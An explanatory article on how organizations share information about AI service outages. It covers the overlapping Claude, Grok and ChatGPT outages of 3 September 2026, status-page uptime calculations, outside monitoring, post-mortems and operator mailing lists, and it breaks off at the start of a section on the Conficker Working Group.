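# Sharing information between organizations about AI outages and systemic failures

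## What an AI outage is, and what nobody could establish on 3 September 2026

Sharing information about AI outages means that organizations affected by the failure of an AI service tell one another what they know about it. They need to do this because each sees only part of the failure. An AI provider, a company that runs AI models for others to use over the internet, can read its error logs. The data center's owner knows whether the power or cooling failed. Customers know which of their tasks stopped, and a regulator may know only what the press reports. Organizations can pool this knowledge through public status pages, private channels between engineers, industry-wide member organizations, common formats for incident reports, joint records of past failures, mandatory reports to authorities, and maps of the suppliers that many firms share. Most of these methods have precedents in cybersecurity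 and finance.

On Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services had overlapping outages. People outside the companies had to guess the causes from status posts and a few sentences from spokespeople.

### Three failures in one morning

The services were Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok, and OpenAI's ChatGPT (along with its coding tool, Codex). SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and many reports still call it xAI. Outages at any one of the three are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

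The times below are Pacific, and most come from WIRED. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the hour at which OpenAI closed its incident. The explanation for Claude's outage comes from a spokesperson's statement in Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*.

| Service | Start | End | Length | Cause the company gave |
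|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue", with no further detail |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 3 h 35 min | An outage at the company's Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. (fix in place); 9:55 a.m. (incident closed) | 34 min to the fix | A routing error |

Claude's failure was partial and uneven. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves Anthropic's status posts with their times. The company had identified the cause by 6:41, listed the affected models at 6:50, and by 8:25 was reporting errors in only two of them, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Grok failed more broadly. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), it went down on the web, in the mobile apps, inside the social network X, and in the eastern and western US versions of its API (the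 interface through which other companies' software calls a model).

The 34 minutes for ChatGPT run from the start of the routing error to the fix, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI later recorded a second period of elevated errors. This affects estimates of how long all three services were down together. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and put the overlap at 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from 7:43 to 9:16, so the figure counts ChatGPT as failing until Claude recovered. If the routing error ended at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes, plus any part of the second period that fell before 9:16. A firm whose backup plan is to switch to another provider would plan differently for half an hour than for an hour and a half.

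Accounts also conflict on which service failed first. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* names Grok as the earliest confirmed failure, yet it puts the start of Claude's errors at about 6:23 and Grok's at 6:30. Pulsetic's copy has Anthropic's first post at 6:26. Claude comes first on any of these figures, but the gap is too small to show which service failed first, because a status post records when a company announced a problem, and one company may have been quicker to announce than the other.

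Users also reported trouble that morning with Gemini, Google's AI service, and several headlines counted it as a fourth outage. Google acknowledged no incident, recorded none on its status dashboard and did not answer WIRED's questions. However, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) relays a finding by the news site Ars Technica that outside monitors saw Gemini API calls failing between about 7:45 and 8:15. That window matches OpenAI's routing error almost to the minute, which might be due to a burst of diverted traffic, a network fault that affected both companies, or coincidence. Only Google has the logs that could settle it. The unconfirmed fourth outage is nevertheless recorded as fact in at least one lasting record, the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its machine-written entry, *Simultaneous Outages Hit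 Major AI Chatbots Globally* (OECD, 2026), lists Gemini with the other three and describes the disruptions as "confirmed by the companies".

### The search for a shared cause

Simultaneous outages in one industry usually point to a shared supplier, and the first suspect was Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. 9to5Google raised the possibility during the outages, because user reports of Azure problems had jumped and all three providers use Azure. Such a jump is weak evidence, since people who cannot reach ChatGPT may well report a fault in whatever they believe it runs on. Microsoft's public dashboard showed no broad incident, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, reported none either. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, told ITPro that its services were "operating normally" and that any report to the contrary was incorrect (*Outages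 at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

SpaceXAI provided a better lead that afternoon, when it apologized to Grok's users for "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and to "our impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong. Musk wrote only that the company was taking corrective action.

Anthropic is one such partner. In June, Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that SpaceX had rented Anthropic the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, after delays in the links between it and two other sites made it hard to use for Grok. The building holds about 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws some 300 megawatts, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*. SpaceX described the arrangement as broader in its S-1, the filing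 a US company makes before selling shares to the public. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gets capacity across both Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

If Anthropic has the whole of Colossus 1, a failure confined to that building should not have taken Grok down for three and a half hours, so the fault was probably at another site or affected more than one. But according to the filing, Anthropic also has space at Colossus II, so a fault in Memphis could still have caused Claude's outage. SpaceXAI did not name the site in its apology. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and Engadget noted that Anthropic had not said whether its problems were related to SpaceXAI's data center. Anthropic also runs on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, so "infrastructure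 issue" could refer to many places.

The reporting from that week therefore establishes a shared facility but not a shared cause. The circumstantial case that the Claude and Grok outages had the same cause is fairly strong, because they began within minutes of each other and one company rents computers from the other, which apologized to the companies renting from it. Proving the connection would still require a statement from either company that the machines that failed in Memphis were serving Claude.

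The case is much weaker for ChatGPT. Its trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people shut out of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek considers a similar explanation, in which the extra load comes from software that retries failed requests and switches automatically to a backup provider. Extra load from either source could have triggered the routing error, but OpenAI's spokesperson didn't mention any. OpenAI has since marked its status record of the incident "Write-up published", so the company's account is no longer limited to the spokesperson's two sentences. The outages may also have overlapped by coincidence, but nobody can estimate how likely that is without a record of earlier outages.

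### Terms, and the places where a service can fail

An outage is a period in which a service is unavailable or returns errors to many users. In a degradation, the service still answers, but more slowly or less well than it should. Providers use these words loosely. OpenAI's status page showed "degraded performance" when Gizmodo checked it, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the incident as "minor". But the routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users, so the incident was an outage by the definition above.

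An AI service can fail at four layers. The top layer is the product, which includes the apps, the login system and the stored conversations. In one post-mortem (an account, written after an incident ends, of its course, cause and remedies), OpenAI describes a configuration update that changed routing in a way that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. That service could no longer fetch essential user data, and logins, conversations and image generation broke twice in one night. The next layer is model serving, the software and machines that hold a model in memory and run requests through it. Trouble at this layer tends to differ from model to model, as it did with Claude on 3 September. The third layer is the data center, with its chips, power and cooling. The fourth is the network that connects data centers to one another and to users.

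The two lower layers often belong to an upstream supplier, a company whose data centers, networks or software an AI provider depends on. According to OpenAI (2026), one such supplier made a mistake in network maintenance on 23 July 2026 that disrupted traffic into and out of a whole region. Service had come back by 11:16 a.m. when the supplier's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic disrupted it again. Recovery took until 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the incident began.

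Users may see symptoms in one layer when the fault lies in another. Claude's errors varied by model, yet Anthropic attributed them to infrastructure. Error messages can also be misleading. During an incident on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected Codex requests with code 429, the standard web response for "too many requests", which gave customers good reason to suspect their own usage (OpenAI, 2026).

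That incident was also a small common-cause failure, in which one shared fault makes several services fail. A single configuration rollout used up internal capacity shared by several products, so Codex rejected requests, ChatGPT logins failed and the API slowed down on the same evening. The same thing happens across companies. Tauschek recounts that in June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several of its own services because one of its storage systems relied on a supplier that had failed along with Google Cloud. Customers who had bought from both companies as a safeguard still had a single point of failure.

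A systemic failure affects many organizations that depend on the same thing, either all at once or by spreading among them. The term describes how far the damage reaches, while a "common-cause" failure is one in which several things break for the same reason. In October 2025, a defect in the system that manages internet addresses for one AWS database service caused failures in other AWS services in the same region for more than 14 hours, disrupting ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and Atlassian. That was both a common-cause and a systemic failure. If the overload theory of 3 September is right, ChatGPT's outage was part of a systemic failure in which the providers had no broken component in common, and the trouble would have spread from one to another through their customers.

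The distinction made little difference to those customers on the day. As CircleID points out, an organization that relies on switching between a few AI providers is in much the same position whether the providers fail separately around the same time or share one failure. The distinction matters afterward because a common cause will disrupt the same group of services again unless someone removes it, while an overload calls for limits on retries and some warning to the provider that customers will switch to next.

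### Four uses of sharing

Organizations can pool information about outages to notice a failure, warn others of it, learn from it afterwards, or map dependencies before anything fails. On 3 September, different parties held the information that was missing for each of these purposes.

The provider has the best instruments for detecting an outage but is not always the first to report it. Engadget found that users of Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, were reporting trouble with ChatGPT from about 7:30. OpenAI puts the start of the routing error at 7:43, and Pulsetic's copy of its first public notice is timed 7:58. Some of the earliest complaints may have come from people who had heard about the problems with Claude and Grok, and only OpenAI could compare the complaints with its error rates. Gemini's case was similar. Outside monitors had recorded failed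 API calls and Google had the explanation, but nobody publicly connected the two.

Warnings need to be fast, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI had information that others lacked. Anthropic had identified the cause of its errors by 6:41, about an hour before ChatGPT faltered. The status pages showed that Claude and Grok were down, but OpenAI and Google could not see how long the outages would last or how much traffic was leaving the two services, which an operator would want to know before a wave of diverted users arrived. SpaceXAI knew that a data center had failed and which tenants were in it, but it made its public statement in the afternoon, after it had restored everything. Cursor and Duke University's IT office passed on what they could observe from outside. Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, attributed its own outage to Grok and Claude, as 9to5Google reported. Duke's IT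 office, whose notices appear in Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), told staff and students at 10:04 Pacific time that OpenAI's services seemed to be working again, but did not confirm it until 11:33.

Organizations can wait days or weeks for the information they need to learn from an outage, but it must be more detailed than a warning. OpenAI's account of 23 July is a good example of a useful post-mortem. It shows that a supplier's automatic defenses can take a service down again just as it recovers, which any company might want to know. But OpenAI did not name the supplier, so the supplier's other customers cannot tell that the lesson concerns them. After 3 September, SpaceXAI held the knowledge of what failed in Memphis and what the "corrective action" was. Near misses, events that could have caused an outage or other harm but did not, are harder still to learn from because nobody outside the company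 notices them. If a fourth provider took on the diverted traffic that morning and nearly failed, only its own engineers know.

A customer that read SpaceX's filing in the spring could have worked out before the outage that Claude and Grok were poor backups for each other, since both relied on the same company's data centers. It could not have worked out how poor, because Anthropic knows which of its models run in which buildings and how quickly it can move them, SpaceXAI knows who its other tenants are, and each customer knows only the names of the providers it pays. Tauschek advises companies to record the cloud, region, network path and login provider behind every important use of AI, and not to count two models as independent until they have done so. Customers can't get much of this information unless their providers supply it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told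 ITPro that when several large providers fail together and nobody establishes why, their customers cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failure is to recur.

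## Status pages and outside monitoring of AI services

A status page is a public web page where a company reports whether its services are working. During an outage, it is the only official information available to most customers of an AI provider. Because the provider writes the page itself, customers often compare it with outside monitors, which collect users' complaints, send test requests or measure the network.

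### How a status page works

Many companies run their status pages on ready-made software such as Atlassian's Statuspage. Anthropic appears to be one of them, since LLMStatus, a site that tracks AI services, reads Claude's condition from a Statuspage feed. A company using Statuspage divides its service into components. Anthropic (2026) listed six on 26 August 2026, including the claude.ai app, the API and a version for government. Staff put each component in one of five states: operational, under maintenance, degraded performance, partial outage or major outage.

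When something breaks, staff open an incident and post updates labeled by stage. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in some ChatGPT services* (2023) follows the usual sequence. The company was "investigating" at 1:23 p.m., had "identified" the problem at 1:54, was "monitoring" the recovery at 2:25 and marked the incident "resolved" at 3:04.

Statuspage calculates the page's headline from the status of its components, using the rules in Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations*. "Major System Outage" appears only if every component has a major outage. If claude.ai failed completely while the government version kept working, the headline would be "Partial System Outage". A partial outage of claude.ai alone would produce "Minor Service Outage". Similar rules set the severity of each incident, but staff can override the result.

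People also decide whether to post anything on a status page. StatusGator, which sells alerts based on status pages and user reports, says that engineers usually investigate first, then someone assigns a severity, a communications team drafts a message and managers approve it.

Customers can subscribe to a status page's updates, and their software can read many pages through machine-readable feeds. Barua, the founder of the monitoring company IncidentHub, used such feeds to count 30,246 outages at 1,082 providers in the first half of 2026, including 2,730 at 34 AI companies. In *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (Barua, 2026), he warns against ranking providers by these counts, because each company chooses what to post and whether to group several faults into one entry. Google Cloud posted two incidents in those six months, while AWS and Azure each posted 14. All three also give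 logged-in customers a private dashboard of faults that affect their own accounts, according to IncidentHub's *Cloud Outage Monitoring*, so the public page may not be a provider's most complete official account.

### Working out uptime

Uptime is the percentage of time that a service is available. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's uptime at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026 and calls this substandard for business software. An uptime of 99.05% is equivalent to about 20.5 hours of downtime over 90 days.

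Those 20.5 hours may represent much more time on the clock. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains that Statuspage counts a partial outage as only 30% as bad as a major one:

uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes

An uptime of 99.05% could therefore mean 20.5 hours of major outage or 68.4 hours of partial outage. The company incident.io, which sells competing software, counts partial outages in full, as it explains in *Status Pages*. Neither company counts degraded performance at all.

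| Trouble over 90 days | Uptime by Statuspage's rule | Uptime by incident.io's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5 hours of major outage | 99.05% | 99.05% |
| 68.4 hours of partial outage | 99.05% | 96.83% |
| 68.4 hours of degraded performance | 100% | 100% |

The choice of components matters almost as much. On Anthropic's August page, claude.ai had 99.36% uptime (13.8 hours lost), the API had 99.46% (11.7 hours) and the government version had 100%. The average of all six components was 99.59% (8.9 hours). But incident.io counts a group of components as down whenever any one of them is down. By that rule, the six together would have had 99.36% uptime if their failures always coincided and 97.54% (53 hours lost) if they never did. Uptime also depends on the period measured, and eleven weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had shown 98.82% for claude.ai.

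Some published uptime figures are hard to reconcile with the incidents listed beside them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found Codex at 100% uptime over 90 days on 4 September 2026, the day after an outage for which OpenAI had listed four Codex components as affected. Either company's formula would give that result if OpenAI had marked the components as degraded. Statuspage also lets page owners edit past downtime, which helps them correct mistakes but means old figures can change.

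Vendors that add up the time incidents stay open report far worse reliability. IsDown (2026) counted 282 hours of incident time at Anthropic in February 2026, or 42% of the month, and Pulsetic's *OpenAI vs. ChatGPT* gives OpenAI a 90-day uptime of 87.26%. These totals exaggerate downtime because a company may leave an incident open long after most customers have recovered. Barua mentions a storage incident at the cloud company Scaleway that stayed open for about 51 days while engineers rolled out a fix region by region.

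### What outside monitors can and cannot detect

Sites such as Downdetector and Outage.Report count complaints and flag a problem when the number jumps well above normal. This can reveal failures that a company never posts. Talluri, Overweel and colleagues collected complaints about 12 services in 2019 and 2020 for *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021). They found 952 complaints about a failure on 7 May 2019 that did not appear on Facebook's status page. They also compared complaints with the official record of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All three incidents that GitHub classed as major coincided with complaints. Many minor ones did not, and neither did the only critical one, a 20-minute problem with notifications.

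Complaints are a poor guide to how long a failure lasts. For 23 July 2026, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT Down?* shows 46 reports over 30 minutes, while OpenAI put the impact at 6 hours 42 minutes. The site's record starts at 11:43 a.m. Pacific time, so it misses the first wave of errors that morning. Two days later, the site overstated the duration. It logged one outage of 3 hours 13 minutes, but OpenAI described two disruptions totaling 85 minutes, an hour and a half apart.

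A test request comes from a program that logs in or queries a model at regular intervals and records errors and response times. It can detect a failure as soon as users encounter it, without relying on complaints. Hicks and Collins report in *What Complex Failure Modes at Anthropic and X Reveal* that on 13 April 2026 ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, measured a rise in server errors at claude.ai during a login failure that Anthropic was slow to acknowledge. However, a program can detect failures only in the services it tests. On 10 April, several Claude models failed while Opus kept working, so a program that queried only Opus would have missed the failure.

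Network measurement checks whether the internet's address system can find a service and whether traffic can reach it. If both work and the servers still return errors, the fault is probably inside the service. Hicks and Collins used this reasoning to rule out Cloudflare as the cause of a failure at X on 2 April 2026, though many reports had blamed the company. The method narrows down where a fault lies but does not identify its cause. When Cloudflare did fail in November 2025, ThousandEyes (2025) could tell from outside that servers were failing to process requests, but Cloudflare's own review identified the root cause.

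### Ookla's count of bad days

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, tracked AI services by analyzing 3.7 million US complaints from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted "high-signal" days, on which a service received more than ten times its own median daily number of complaints. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 across four AI services. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

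The count of high-signal days doesn't measure downtime, because a ten-minute failure and an all-day failure can each produce one such day. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the service and how readily they complain. The threshold, more than ten times the monthly median, differs between services. ChatGPT's median was 1,166 reports a day in April 2026, so a high-signal day would need more than 11,660 reports, while a service with a median of 20 would need more than 200.

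Claude's rapid growth makes its count especially hard to interpret. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July. If Ookla took the median over the whole study, about two fifths of the days it included came before the steady flow, which would make the threshold low for the much larger user base of 2026. Still, growth can't fully explain the result, because Anthropic's own uptime figures for the spring were poor.

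### What providers publish afterwards

Post-mortems vary greatly in detail. Cloudflare published a very detailed one on the day of its 18 November 2025 outage. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated traffic. The software that carries customers' traffic could accept at most 200 entries in that file, and it crashed when the larger file exceeded that limit.

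Prince also explains why the diagnosis took so long. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the new copy was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, and this strengthened the wrong theory. Prince includes the query, the faulty code and a timeline, which engineers elsewhere could use to look for the same weakness.

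OpenAI's account of the failed network maintenance on 23 July 2026 is shorter but explains how the failure happened. The supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to more devices than intended and removed network routes. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere at 8:49 a.m., 65 minutes after the errors started. OpenAI did not name the supplier, but Notebookcheck points to a post-incident review for the same date in Microsoft's public Azure history, concerning its West US region. OpenAI uses Azure, so the supplier may well have been Microsoft, though the matching date does not prove it.

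OpenAI has been more open about its own mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported that a routing change on 14 July sent too much ChatGPT traffic to too few machines for about 40 minutes. On 25 July, its engineers reversed a faulty configuration, but a separate bug in the deployment system let an automated process install it again. The second case is a useful warning to anyone who relies on reversing changes to fix problems, and OpenAI could report it without embarrassing a supplier.

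### Worse answers without an outage

A model can also respond promptly, with no error code, and give worse answers than it should. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that had this effect. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and more of them from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and credited users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults. Its later post-mortem covered three bugs, which The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes as sending requests to the wrong servers, putting odd characters or broken code into answers, and selecting lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three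 Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems had at first looked like normal variation.

The quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, declined in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default. The second contained a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from its staff. The company quoted the harmful instruction in full and dated each change and fix, so customers can work out which results to distrust. But it published this account about seven weeks after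 the first change, and a software consultant criticized the delay in LeadDev.

The fault may also lie between the model and the customer. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) examines gateways, programs that distribute a customer's requests among several AI providers. In one failure, two requests from the same conversation each read its history, added a new turn and saved the result, so the second save erased the turn the first had added. Every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were testing how well the model kept to its assigned persona, and the scores fell when many requests ran at once.

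Outsiders can detect some changes in a model without grading its answers. Some APIs return log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x", request a single token in reply, and average each candidate's log probability. They repeat this later and calculate the average difference between the two sets. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they then shuffle all the replies into random groups many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears by chance.

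Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. One study used such checks to monitor 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, returned the data the checks need. The checks also can't show whether answers have become worse, because new chips or serving software can also change the results.

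### How status pages fail

Late posting is the best-documented weakness of status pages. For Cloudflare's outage, IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) records the first notice at 11:48 UTC. Prince puts the start at 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline, so the notice came 20 to 28 minutes after the outage began. For other incidents, Outage.Report and StatusGator compare official notices with user reports, and Anthropic (2026) lists when the impact began and when each update was posted.

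| Incident | Delay counted from | Time to first official notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 23 January 2025 | StatusGator's early warning | 5 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Start of impact | 20–28 min |
| ChatGPT, 19 July 2026 | First user reports | 28 min |
| ChatGPT, 25 July 2026 | First user reports | 15 min |
| ChatGPT, 20 August 2026 | First user reports | 39 min |
| Claude models, 8 November 2026 | Start of impact | 10 min |
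| Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, 12 November 2026 | Start of impact | 1 h 49 min |
| Apple sign-in for Claude, 14 November 2026 | Start of impact | 6 h 42 min |
| Claude models, 16 November 2026 | Start of impact | 17 min |

These are only a few cases, and StatusGator profits when people believe official pages are slow. But the times Anthropic and Cloudflare reported themselves also show delays of ten minutes or more. The August notice for ChatGPT came after the outage had ended, since complaints had lasted only 24 minutes. Narrow faults had the longest delays, probably because they produce too few errors to set off alarms. Some short failures are never posted. StatusGator recorded a Claude problem of about ten minutes that Anthropic did not acknowledge, although it did post a four-minute one on 10 November 2026.

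A status page can also become unreachable. Anthropic's did on 14 August 2026 because of an invalid security certificate, which the company fixed about three hours after posting a notice. Outside monitors can become unreachable too. Downdetector went down with Cloudflare in November 2025, according to a reader's comment on the Linux blog post *Cloudflare outage on Nov 18, 2025* (2025).

Other notices arrive in time but contain little that a customer can use. Anthropic's first post on 16 November 2026 consisted of "We are currently investigating this issue", and customers waited another 13 minutes to learn that the issue involved Sonnet 5.5 and other models. Companies are also often vague about their suppliers. When the Microsoft 365 connector had problems, Anthropic referred to "an upstream provider" for nearly four hours before naming Microsoft and linking to its status page. When a fault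 at one AWS site affected many companies, some mentioned AWS in their notices and others referred only to an unnamed supplier. StatusGator could class the second group only as "likely" related.

Providers have reasons to disclose little about outages. Under its cloud contracts, Atlassian owes some customers a credit if monthly uptime falls below 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers must claim the credit themselves, and Atlassian uses its own monitoring to decide whether they qualify. Customers can learn from a public notice that they may have a claim. Talluri and colleagues add that employees who approve notices may fear a bad performance review, and that a long list of small faults can make a careful company look unreliable. Atlassian also promotes its uptime display to status page owners as "a sales tool", which gives them little encouragement to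 record every partial outage.

### A checklist for a good status page

A provider designing a page, or a customer judging one, can look for these features:

- Components match what customers actually use. Anthropic's list covers products, yet its failures often affect particular models, so each model should have its own entry.
- Software posts a first notice when errors pass a set level, and staff add details later. Cloudflare's automated test detected the November failure at 11:31, 17 minutes before the first notice.
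- Each incident shows when the impact began, when the company posted and when service returned.
- The uptime formula appears beside the percentage, along with the minutes spent in each state, including degraded performance. Any later edit is visible.
- Worse answers have their own category, with the affected models and dates, so that customers can recheck their work.
- Updates follow a template and remain online. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage* found that, of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, only Google kept its full log of updates on the incident page.
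- The company names any supplier involved. If a contract forbids that, it gives at least the region and the type of service that failed.
- The page has its own hosting and login system, someone checks its certificate, and customers know where to look if it goes down.
- Customers can subscribe to single components, and their software can read the same information through a feed.
- The company commits to a deadline for post-mortems and links each one to its incident.

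## Talking between operators during an outage

Network engineers have long asked one another for information when status pages are late or vague. They do this on mailing lists and by telephone, often across companies that compete for the same customers and have no contract obliging them to answer. In *Creating connectivity*, Meier-Hahn (2015) explains that competing carriers, access providers and content companies tolerate this because none of them has a product to sell unless their networks connect.

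Two of the best-known channels are open mailing lists. The outages list is for reporting failures, and the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) list covers network operations in general. The outages list has traditionally let anyone subscribe and post, without vetting or moderation. NANOG is also relaxed about identity. When Herrin (2025) recalled a lightly enforced rule that members use their real names, another member replied that no such rule existed. Both lists have public archives, so a customer or journalist can quote anything members post.

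### The Zoom outage of 16 April 2025

Zoom, the video-calling service, became unreachable at 2:25 p.m. Eastern time. By 3:08, more than 60,000 users had complained to Downdetector, according to Entrepreneur (2025). The first post in Zoom's incident log (Zoom, 2025) came at 3:17 and reported "domain name resolution issues", meaning that computers could not look up the address of zoom.us in the domain name system (DNS). But the status page was at status.zoom.us, and ThousandEyes' *Zoom Outage Analysis* (2025) found that it had failed along with everything else under zoom.us.

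The first report reached the outages list at 3:47. Cary Wiedemann wrote that DNS was reporting that zoom.us and all its subdomains did not exist, while zoom.com led to a Cloudflare error page. Eight minutes later, Sinatra (2025) had found the immediate cause, described in *Zoom Outage 4/16/25 15:30 EDT*. The public record for zoom.us, last changed at 2:25, showed a "serverhold", a status that removes a domain from the DNS directory. Other .us domains were working, so the fault was specific to Zoom's domain.

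At 4:01 Luthman confirmed the zoom.com error from another network, and at 4:13 Jabbour linked to a press report. Service was returning by then. At 5:00 Beckman still could not connect to Zoom over home fiber, although a mobile connection worked, and suggested that Zoom might be under attack. At 5:46 Paine, a vice president at Cloudflare, ruled out an attack and wrote that the registry had lifted the hold and that any remaining trouble probably came from computers that had stored the old DNS answer. Zoom had already posted a command to clear those stored answers as a workaround.

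Beckman was not convinced, because newspapers were reporting that a hacker group had claimed responsibility. That evening Sinatra moved the argument to a separate discussion list and explained why Paine was more credible. Cloudflare ran much of Zoom's web presence, while the newspaper story relied on a television station that had not confirmed the claim. Sinatra also had DNS records showing that the domain was missing, which a flood of hostile traffic would not explain.

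Zoom published its own explanation at 8:16 p.m. GoDaddy Registry, which runs .us, had shut the domain down by mistake after a miscommunication with Markmonitor, which managed the domain for Zoom. There had been no attack. Members of the list had known the immediate cause more than four hours before Zoom announced it, but they could not tell why the registry had imposed the hold, which only the companies involved knew. The list's first message about the outage came 82 minutes after it began and half an hour after Zoom's own notice. Nothing in the thread suggests that the discussion sped up the repair.

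### Finding the edges of a failure

A mailing list can help more when its members can route around the fault. On 25 November 2025, Cogent, a carrier that sells connectivity to other networks, had an outage in Texas. Gould (2025) gave NANOG a workaround in the first message, *internet - at least texas*, reporting that four connections in San Antonio had deteriorated and that disconnecting Cogent was helping the other three. Engineers in Austin and McAllen reported the same problem and remedy. Another engineer's report of no problem in Houston or Dallas was just as useful because it suggested that the fault was local. A Cogent customer later posted the carrier's notice, which listed the affected region as Texas and Mexico but gave no cause.

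The next day a member suggested that engineers had needed to disconnect Cogent by hand because of how its equipment had behaved in earlier failures. It had kept announcing that it could deliver traffic it was losing, so other networks kept sending more. Customers of an AI provider could face the same problem if its API accepts requests it cannot complete, because software that switches providers only after a refused connection would never switch.

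A post to a mailing list sometimes reaches an engineer who can fix the problem. In August 2026 a customer near San Francisco described lost traffic on AT&T's network in *AS7018 upstream loss via 32.130.88.22 (SF Bay Area)* (2026). A reader named Josh, evidently from AT&T, found a faulty link and took it out of the path. The same month Owolabi (2026), in *AS6939 (Hurricane Electric) packet loss on Helsinki/Piter-IX-bound path; Lagos, Nigeria origin*, wrote to both lists from Lagos and saw some improvement within an hour. Owolabi guessed that "someone somewhere saw the message" but never learned who.

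### Vetted lists and a hotline

Engineers are more careful with details that could help an attacker or embarrass a customer. Streiner explained on NANOG that people with sensitive information need some assurance that it will reach those who can act on it and will keep it confidential, which an open forum cannot provide.

NSP-SEC was a mailing list for security staff at network providers. Its founding announcement, *NSP Security List* (2002), limited membership to people actively dealing with security incidents, including operators, equipment vendors and researchers, and excluded the press. NSP-SEC asked applicants whether security was part of their job and whether they had authority to act on their own networks. Existing members also had to recommend them. A member under attack could therefore write directly to someone able to stop it, which was faster than calling another company's front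 desk.

Little of the list's traffic is public, but one message shows how members used it. *Slow distributed SSH scan, list of IPs* (Jaeger, October 2009) listed the addresses of machines that were probing other computers for a way in. Jaeger labeled each address with the network responsible for it, so members could find the machines on their own networks and shut them down. There is no record of how many did so.

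INOC-DBA is a telephone hotline that connects the control rooms and security teams of network companies. Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet infrastructure, launched it in 2002 with help from Cisco, according to the nonprofit's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A*. A caller dials the number that identifies a network on the internet, and a chosen group of phones rings there. Applicants register online and wait a day or two for approval, according to Upadhaya's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System* (2008). There is no public archive of the calls, and there seems to be no published account of an outage in which the hotline helped.

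### The Conficker Working Group

The best-documented case of joint action was the response to Conficker, a computer worm that spread to millions of machines from late 2008. According to the Conficker Working Group (2010), each infected machine generated 250 internet addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to control only one of those addresses, so the defenders had to block them all.

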